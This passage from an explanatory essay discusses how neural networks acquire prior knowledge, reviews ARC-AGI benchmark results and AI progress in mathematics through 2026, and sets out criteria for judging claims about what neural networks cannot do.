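Pretraining can supply at least some intuitive physics. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta studied a network that had learned to predict the missing parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for example, an object might vanish behind a screen. The network's prediction error was usually larger for the impossible clip, and even a version trained on only a week of video did better than chance. In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind had found that a network learned such expectations only if its architecture represented each object separately. Garrido's network did not,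 so engineers apparently don't have to build in a notion of objects, although doing so may reduce the amount of data needed.

Practice on many small tasks can teach a network how to learn. Lake and Baroni's transformer learned miniature languages this way, and Dasgupta and colleagues' LSTM learned to work out causal systems. Both networks' weights stayed frozen during the tests, so practice had given them a procedure for using new examples.

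Neural networks can also get prior knowledge from text. In 2023, Yue Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 play Crafter, a survival game similar to a flat Minecraft. They gave it the paper that introduced the game, and a program described the screen in words. With no training on the game, GPT-4 outscored networks that had trained on it for a million steps. A network with random weights could not use such text, so prior knowledge in a prompt helps only a network that already has some in its weights.

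### How simulated tasks teach a prior

The mathematics is clearest for practice on many tasks. Take the assumption that things which look alike behave alike. Suppose that in half of all games, red blocks are either all deadly or all harmless, with equal probability. In the other half, a coin toss decides for each block separately. A player touches two red blocks and dies both times. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the blocks in this game are all alike is

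$$
P(\text{alike} \mid \text{two deaths}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14} = \tfrac23
$$

and the probability that the next red block is deadly is

$$
\tfrac23\cdot 1 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac56
$$

A player who assumed that every block was a separate coin toss would still put it at 1/2.

If a computer generates 1,600 such games, we can train a network on them to predict the third block from the first two. In 400 games, all the red blocks are deadly. In another 200 or so, separate coin tosses make the first two deadly. The network receives the same input in all 600 games, so it has to give the same output. The third block is deadly in about 400 + 100 = 500 of them, so the output with the lowest average loss is 500/600, or 5/6. Training therefore pushes the network towards the answer that Bayes' rule gives, although nobody has programmed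 the rule into it.

Samuel Müller and colleagues turned this into a general method in 2021, which they called prior-data fitted networks. A person writes a program that generates tasks. The network receives some data *D* from a task and a new input *x*, and assigns a probability *q* to each possible answer *y*. Training minimises

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big]
$$

averaged over the generated tasks. This average is lowest when *q* equals the Bayesian prediction for the mix of tasks in the program. A real transformer only comes close, because its size and training are limited.

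Causal networks such as Do-PFN use the same principle. The best-known network based on this principle is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as patient records. Noah Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported in 2025 that a version trained on roughly a hundred million artificial tables did very well on real tables with up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it predicted better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest other methods did after four hours of tuning.

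The network's prior is only as accurate as the generator that produces its training games. If red blocks were alike in only a tenth of the simulated games, the same two deaths would lead to an answer of 59% instead of 83%, and a network trained on those games would be too cautious about generalizing in the original ones.

Tom McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a neural network on simulated tasks to build a hand-written prior into its starting weights. They began with an existing Bayesian program that can learn an artificial language from a few examples, such as the set of all strings that repeat "ab". It can do this because its prior favours languages with short descriptions. They drew thousands of languages from this prior and adjusted an LSTM's starting weights until the LSTM could learn each new language with a little training.

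The resulting network learned new artificial languages from a handful of examples about as well as the Bayesian program did, while an ordinary LSTM did much worse. It took at most a few minutes per language, whereas the program could take days. McCoy and Griffiths also trained the network on millions of words of English spoken to children, far more than the program could handle. The prior helped only slightly with English, possibly because a prior matters less with so much text, or because the prior for artificial languages doesn't suit English very well.

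The same network can thus have the prior of a hand-built program and still learn from large amounts of messy data. But someone had to write the prior first, as with EMPA. Pretraining on text and video avoids that work but requires far more data.

### The ARC tests

In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a test meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is supposed to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as simple geometry, how to count small numbers, and the fact that objects persist. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every object drops to the bottom of the grid.

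Networks did badly on these puzzles for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* then reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The model's training had included the test's public practice puzzles. Chollet and colleagues made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the released o3 scored 3% in May 2025.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, much like the ones that Dubey and colleagues gave to people. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 of them, while the best language model scored 0.37%. The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needed compared with a person:

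$$
\text{score} = \min\!\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^{2}\right)
$$

A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1%. The organisers planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as a person, and a model that finishes a level at that limit still scores 4%. Under that limit, an average below 1% means that the models left nearly all the levels unfinished, rather than finishing them slowly.

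The scores then rose very quickly. The table combines Chollet's figure for o3 and ARC Prize's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 with later entries from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | May 2025 | 3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Late 2025 | 37.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
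| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 come from an adapted setup. In the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, and the strongest GPT-6.2 model, Astra, scored 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the model keeps only the notes it writes in the standard setup, while the adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

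The adapted setup therefore gives the model a better memory but no knowledge of the games. Other programs built around a model do contain such knowledge. The Decoder reports that when researchers built one by hand for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In that case, most of the useful prior knowledge came from the people who wrote the program.

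In the adapted setup, ARC Prize also compared GPT-6 Astra's efficiency with that of about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, the model used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it used about half as many. The median is a lower standard than the one in the original scoring, which was the second-best of ten first-time players. Even so, the result went against ARC Prize's expectation that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI.

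### What kind of prior do these models have?

Language models came to ARC-AGI-3 with priors, but these often misled them. An analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%, found that the models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks. People make such mistakes too, as the game with the princess shows, but they usually drop a wrong guess sooner.

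GPT-6 Astra did much better at turning what it saw into rules. Its notes recorded positions, mechanisms and plans in a compact notation that it made up as it went along. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He added that outsiders don't know how robust the ability is, or much about how the system works. The notes give him a good case that symbols are useful for such games, but the model wrote its own notation, which is some reason to doubt that engineers must build symbols in.

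Models may also have become familiar with the puzzles. In 2025 the ARC Prize team noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. The hidden test puzzles still have new rules, so memory alone can't solve them, but practice on thousands of similar puzzles gives a model strong prior knowledge. Such practice is less likely to explain the results on ARC-AGI-3, which was only six months old when GPT-6 nearly completed it. However, ARC Prize points out that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and fully predictable, with fixed goals, so they resemble the real world only a little.

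Two small networks show how much a prior designed for the test can achieve. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one chip. Its architecture preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grids, and its training data include altered copies of the puzzles, typically with rotated grids or swapped colours, which teach the network that most rules don't depend on direction or colour. The network solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions another network of about the same size, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither was trained on internet text, so broad general knowledge can't explain their scores, but they can only solve ARC puzzles.

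### How much experience does a network need?

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not what the model learned beforehand. The reviewer's complaint about Frostbite was that the gamer had years of earlier experience and DQN had none. That complaint now applies in reverse, because today's language models have read far more than any person could.

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. Its organisers estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, on the order of a hundred thousand times as much. Companies seldom publish how much text they used to train their newest models.

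Some researchers think counting words is misleading. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. But blind children also learn to speak fluently, so most of those bytes can't be necessary for language. Much of what reaches the eyes is also repetitive, and a count of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn from it.

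Evolution also gave children a head start, but the genome limits its size. The human genome has about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, so it holds less than a gigabyte. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up tens of thousands of times as much space. Leaving aside what the rest of the cell and the womb contribute, the prior that the genome provides must therefore be quite compact, though nobody knows how to write it down.

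Experiments with small datasets show that networks can learn more from the amount of language a child encounters than the size of current training sets suggests. The winning network in the 2023 BabyLM contest was trained on at most 100 million words, but on the contest's tests of grammar and understanding it outscored some models trained on trillions. Those tests cover only part of what a language model can do, so a network that does well on them may still be unable to hold a conversation or write a program.

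In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between six months and two years of age, and on the words spoken nearby. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or of other people's minds. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a related study, Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of such video without any words. On visual tests, the best ones reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet.

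These results come from the laboratory of the person who led the 2016 critique, and they weaken the case for building in much knowledge of objects and words. They don't settle it, because 62% is well below what a two-year-old can do with familiar words, and the video covers only about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network also couldn't point, ask for something or pick up the ball. The gap might be closed by more of the same data, by the ability to act, or by a prior that children have and the network lacked. Separating these explanations would require recordings of most of a child's early life and a network that could take part in it.

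## How have past claims fared, and how should a new one be judged?

It is easy to find both critics who were right about neural networks and critics who were wrong, so a fairer record starts from a list written before the outcomes were known. Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford, made such a list by interviewing 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest in psychology, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. She asked them what might keep deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, from matching average adults on the mental skills that economically useful work requires.

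The experts named 40 limitations. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) defines most of them in a line each. The table lists seven of those, plus planning, one of five questions on which Cremer found the clearest disagreement between optimists and pessimists. The last column gives the state of the best systems in late 2026.

| Limitation | What the experts thought was missing | Late 2026 |
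|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Building and taking apart correct sentences | Gone |
| Mathematical reasoning | Finding proofs and following logical deductions | Gone |
| Concept formation | Forming and using abstract concepts | Mostly gone on puzzles, unclear elsewhere |
| Planning | Long-term planning in complex environments | Much smaller, but long tasks still go wrong |
| Causal reasoning | Finding causal relations in data and generalising from them | Partly overcome |
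| Efficient learning | Learning from small amounts of data | Overcome within a prompt, not in training |
| Continual learning | Learning continuously as new data come in | Mostly still there |
| Conscious perception | Experiencing the world from a first-person perspective | No agreed test |

Some of these verdicts are judgement calls. The verdict on grammar is the clearest, since GPT-3 wrote grammatical English within months of the last interview. The verdict on concepts relies on the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores, which come from small and predictable games. A language model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in its prompt, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns during use is available later only if the surrounding program has saved it as text.

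Six of the eight limitations have shrunk or disappeared in under seven years. This shows how long observed weaknesses last, but it doesn't test whether claims of impossibility hold up. Cremer asked experts about weaknesses they could already see, and such a list is almost bound to shrink. Her interviewees also rarely took a definite stance on whether deep learning would overcome these weaknesses.

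Cremer and Whittlestone also mapped which abilities might depend on others. They suggested that grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation all depend on variable binding, the ability to attach symbols to what a network has learned. Networks that nobody designed to bind variables have since acquired grammar and mathematics. Either these networks learned variable binding on their own, or grammar and mathematics don't depend on it. The map also shows continual learning as dependent on flexible memory, meaning knowledge that a system can store, retrieve and update. Networks are still weak at both, which is consistent with the map but doesn't test it.

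The optimists in the survey expected new skills to come from more data and computing power, and one of them thought training on code from GitHub was the kind of small step that could lead to superintelligence. The pessimists thought essential insights were missing. Models have since gained skills in language and mathematics, as the optimists expected. But today's models also use methods that hardly existed in 2019, and a pessimist could fairly count one of these, training a model by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning, as a missing insight.

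### Three claims with dates

In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that this isn't explained in any text, so no language model would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, people were posting correct answers from GPT-3.5. LeCun's claim was about data, and he had underestimated how much can be learned indirectly from text, for example from stories about coffee spilling when someone bumps a table. His example soon appeared in text too, so later models may have read it, but they also handle variations with trays and moving vans. His broader view, that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world, doesn't depend on this example.

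François Chollet wrote in Keras' *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that even with millions of product descriptions and the matching source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the program. Models now do this every day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists creating a website and checking that its features work among the model's abilities. Chollet was writing about networks that turn an input into an output in one go, while current systems write code in pieces, run it and fix the errors. His claim may still be right if it applies only to the networks he described, but few people in 2017 would have read it that narrowly.

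Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued for years that language models can't plan. In 2023 he and his colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced a correct plan only about 12% of the time on average. In a 2024 paper whose title began "LLMs Can't Plan", they argued that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the problem, and so can't be searching for a plan. They recommended letting the model suggest plans and having a separate program check them. Another critic, writing in Communications of the ACM, also counted "utter failures" in non-trivial planning among the basic problems of language models.

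In September 2024 Kambhampati's own group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of their standard problems about stacking blocks, but 52.8% when they replaced the familiar words with misleading ones. It solved about 24% of larger problems that took 20 to 40 steps. A year later, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues compared GPT-5 with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program. The two solved about the same number of standard problems, but GPT-5 did worse than LAMA on problems with scrambled names.

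Kambhampati treated o1 as a new kind of system and kept his claim only for models that answer directly. That is consistent with his argument about computation per token, and the scrambled problems show that wording still affected results more than it should. But the claim no longer describes the systems people use. Everyday tasks also test planning, and the newest models do them well but not reliably. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6%, taking about 40 minutes per task.

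### Original mathematics

Claims about mathematics went out of date faster than any others. In 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that no computer had yet proved a theorem that humans could not. In March of that year, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto went online to mock the more extravagant predictions about AI, and he ended up betting against an AI writing a paper good enough for a prestigious journal. In January 2026 he still thought the models were at about the level of contest problems, as Alberto recounts in *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026). In February, eleven mathematicians published ten small research problems as a challenge. No model came close to solving them all, and Scientific American concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) described real discoveries but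 no "world-beating breakthrough".

The first result that most mathematicians considered major came in May. In 1946 Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Points on a grid give slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An OpenAI model found arrangements with at least

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

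pairs for some fixed δ > 0, which eventually beats the grid by any factor one likes. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which says roughly that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be reversed by other polynomials. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed. As The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports, he said that there are a lot of polynomials to check and that machines are good at checking them.

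That explanation doesn't work for the proofs that followed. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival proof, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 papers, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 results.

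On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers and certified it a day later.

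Even people who expected AI to succeed had thought it would take longer. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that a panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Litt had conceded his bet by August, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

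Most of these earlier statements were true when people made them, because they were about the models of the day. But some people suspected a deeper obstacle. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalled in May that a year earlier people had thought language models might never go beyond their training data (Castelvecchi, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, 2026). If that means proving theorems nobody had proved before, the models have done it.

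Sceptics now make narrower claims. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) grants that models are creative in some ways but says they have not yet developed conceptually new theories, though this may soon change. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, combined in a way nobody had managed before. His first impression of the full proof was that its ingredients are "completely different", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). David Bessis, a former mathematician quoted in Physics World, thinks mathematics was never about churning out theorems.

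Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of the mathematics. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard points out that no human fully understands the proof yet. That seems a poor reason to say that a machine can't do original mathematics. But refuting the claim that AI can't prove new theorems doesn't refute the separate claim that it can't build new theories.

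### What the critics got right

Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten weaknesses, and at least three still apply. Networks need enormous amounts of data, and their answers are hard to explain and can't be fully trusted. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) similarly described deep learning systems as brittle, prone to unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data. Models that fail when someone rewords a puzzle still show this brittleness.

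Success in mathematics may also not carry over to other work. A proof has a precise goal, and a program can check whether a system has reached it, but a research report has no such goal or check. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Optimists have a long record of failed forecasts too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million self-driving Teslas to work as taxis in 2020. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, but they came years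 later and in far smaller numbers.

### Does the past predict the future here?

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that past successes have made deep learning researchers overconfident. They say these researchers have heard for decades that neural networks can't do certain tasks, and have often proved the sceptics wrong, so when they hear that nobody can predict crime or job performance, they dismiss it as another uninformed objection.

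Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the problems differ in kind. Recognising a face is hard to program, but the picture contains the information needed to do it. The data that exist today may not contain enough information to predict whether someone will commit a crime in five years. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict outcomes when the children were 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts. A larger network won't help if the data don't determine the answer, so success at mathematical proofs doesn't show that networks can predict such outcomes.

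They also distinguish technical barriers from socio-technical ones. A self-driving car has to cope with endless rare situations in which one mistake can kill someone, and a good score in the laboratory doesn't show that it will. Their argument is strongest for these two kinds of problem. It is weaker as a general warning, because they also described deep learning as working well "in a limited set of domains and tasks", and that set has since grown a great deal.

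The record is also distorted because people remember wrong predictions better than right ones. LeCun's table is famous because he was wrong. The many people who correctly said in 2022 that the next model would still make things up are rarely mentioned. Timothy Gowers is an exception. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* describes his prediction in 2000 that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics within a century, after a short golden age in which they did the boring parts.

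There is a further problem with any tally of claims that contain the word "never". Such a claim can fail on any day, but no day can confirm it. Suppose that critics make 100 of them and 40 are true. Ten years later, networks have done 30 of the 60 things that they can in fact do. The score is now 30 refuted and none confirmed, which looks like a rout. But 70 claims remain, and 40 of those are true:

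$$\frac{40}{100-30} \approx 57\%$$

A claim that no one has yet refuted is more likely to be true now than when it was first made, even though every claim settled so far turned out to be false.

A new claim that neural networks can't do something is unlikely to hold up if it rests only on nobody having seen how to do it. Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper networks rested largely on nobody knowing how to train them, and several later claims had no better support. Their failure is little evidence against a claim that rests on a proof, or on data that can't contain the answer.

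### Six tests for a new claim

The tally doesn't settle much, so each new claim needs checking on its own merits. Six questions cover most of the problems with past claims.

1. Is the claim about an architecture, a trained network or a system? The model that got all of Mohsenvand's sums wrong, and then got all of them right with an adapter and a runtime, shows how much can hang on this.
2. Which sense of "cannot" does the critic mean? Suitable weights might not exist, training might not find them, the data might not determine the answer, present systems might fail, or some inner property might be missing. A failed test is direct evidence only about present systems.
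3. What does any theorem assume? Common assumptions are fixed precision, a single forward pass, inputs of unlimited length, and data that could follow any distribution. Each of them can fail in practice.
4. Would the argument also rule out something that networks or people already do? Guerzhoy used this test when he showed that a proof about human-like intelligence would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones.
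5. What result would refute the claim? The critic should name one before the test. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that the task didn't need real reasoning.
6. Were current systems tested fairly? The problems must have solutions, the models need room to write their answers, and the test shouldn't count a formatting error as a failure to reason. The models should also be recent, and any comparison with people should let both sides use the same aids.

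### Can transformers solve hard Sudokus?

*What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs*, a 2026 TechRadar article by the chief executive of Pathway, which is developing an alternative to the transformer, argues that Sudoku exposes a structural limit. It cites a 2025 study by another company, Sapient Intelligence, in which o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 all scored 0% on a collection of hard puzzles. The article explains these scores by arguing that each word a model writes commits it to a direction, that it can't keep several possibilities open at once, and that it can't back out of a dead end without putting every intermediate thought into words. It concludes that solving such problems is something "the transformer architecture cannot do".

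The scores show that three trained networks failed, but the article treats this as if it showed that the architecture would fail with any weights. It cites no theorem to establish that, and the known theorems don't establish it either. The limits on a single forward pass apply to inputs that grow without bound, whereas an ordinary Sudoku always has 81 cells. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, so it is hard for every kind of computer, including one built on Pathway's architecture.

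The argument also rules out too much. Brösamle and Eckstein's small transformers solved very hard Sudokus by guessing, backtracking and summarising, without tools. Sapient's own network, which solved about 55% of the puzzles in its study, also consists of transformer blocks, run in a loop. Most people solve a hard Sudoku with a pencil, writing small candidate digits in the cells and rubbing them out when a guess fails, which is close to what the article counts as a weakness in language models.

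It is hard to tell what result would refute the claim. The article dismisses a model that writes and runs a program, because the program then solves the puzzle. That is fair if the claim is about the network alone. The article also dismisses models with extra training on such puzzles, because they supposedly learn surface patterns, and it doesn't regard longer written reasoning as a way forward. The only remaining test is whether a general-purpose model can solve a hard Sudoku without tools, practice or notes. Such a model may well fail, but so would nearly everyone under the same restrictions.

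The test may have been unfair, because the three models dated from early 2025 and were well behind the best ones when the article came out. The critics have some newer evidence in the poor Sudoku results that Utsho and colleagues reported in April 2026, although formatting errors may account for some of those failures. So there is good evidence that leading language models were bad at Sudoku without tools until at least early 2026. Extending that claim to late 2026 would require a test that gives the newest models plenty of room to write and checks their grids with a program. The author's commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

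### The same questions for "it can in principle"

Defenders of neural networks should have to answer the same questions. Someone could reply to Pathway that a transformer can solve any Sudoku in principle, because a large enough network can store the answer to every puzzle. This is true but almost worthless, because nobody could build such a network, let alone train it. There are about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ completed grids, each the solution to at least one puzzle, so a lookup table with one hidden unit per puzzle would need billions of times as many units as a trillion-weight network has weights.

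A useful version of the reply identifies the network and gives its size, precision, training and number of written steps. Brösamle and Eckstein's result is much more useful than the lookup table because they trained networks of a definite size and counted the puzzles those networks solved. The amount of computation also matters, since a method that takes a million tokens per puzzle refutes the claim that networks cannot do the task but doesn't help someone who needs the answer in a second.

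A claim that neural networks can do a task "in principle" can be as hard to refute as a claim that they never will. If its defenders answer every failure by saying that a bigger model is needed, no experiment counts against it. Simon's forecast was better in one respect, because he gave a date and people could see that he had missed it.

### Can AI make scientific discoveries?

The sociologist Harry Collins made a subtler claim after the Navier–Stokes announcement. *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* argues that computers make discoveries only in closed domains, such as chess, mathematics and protein folding, where people have already agreed on what the entities and the data are. His historical example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in numbers that already fitted the laws,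 whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust. Collins thinks that scientists settle such questions as a community, partly by inventing new language, and that language models only imitate members of such a community.

Collins's claim is about how a system takes part in scientific life, so theorems about weights don't bear on it. Neither does the Riemann proof, which by his account belongs to a closed domain. The title says "can't", but Collins answers "Not yet" when he asks whether anyone can build a machine that reproduces human intelligence. The article gives no reason why a system that attended meetings, ran experiments and argued with colleagues for years could not become a member of the scientific community.

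Collins's own career makes the boundary less clear. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists and learned their language by talking to them, without doing physics himself. In 2006 he and a physicist both answered technical questions about the field. Of nine expert judges, seven couldn't tell which was which and two picked Collins as the physicist. He doesn't claim that he became able to contribute to the physics, but the result shows that an outsider can learn through conversation alone to answer technical questions convincingly.

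The claim's main weakness is that no result would refute it as stated. After any success by an AI system, Collins could say that the domain must have been closed all along. He could fix this by naming now a field in which researchers still disagree about what counts as a signal. If an AI system then proposed a new way of separating signal from noise, with its own terms, and the researchers in that field adopted it, he would be wrong. GPT-6 Astra's notation for the ARC games doesn't meet that standard, because nobody else had to agree to use it.
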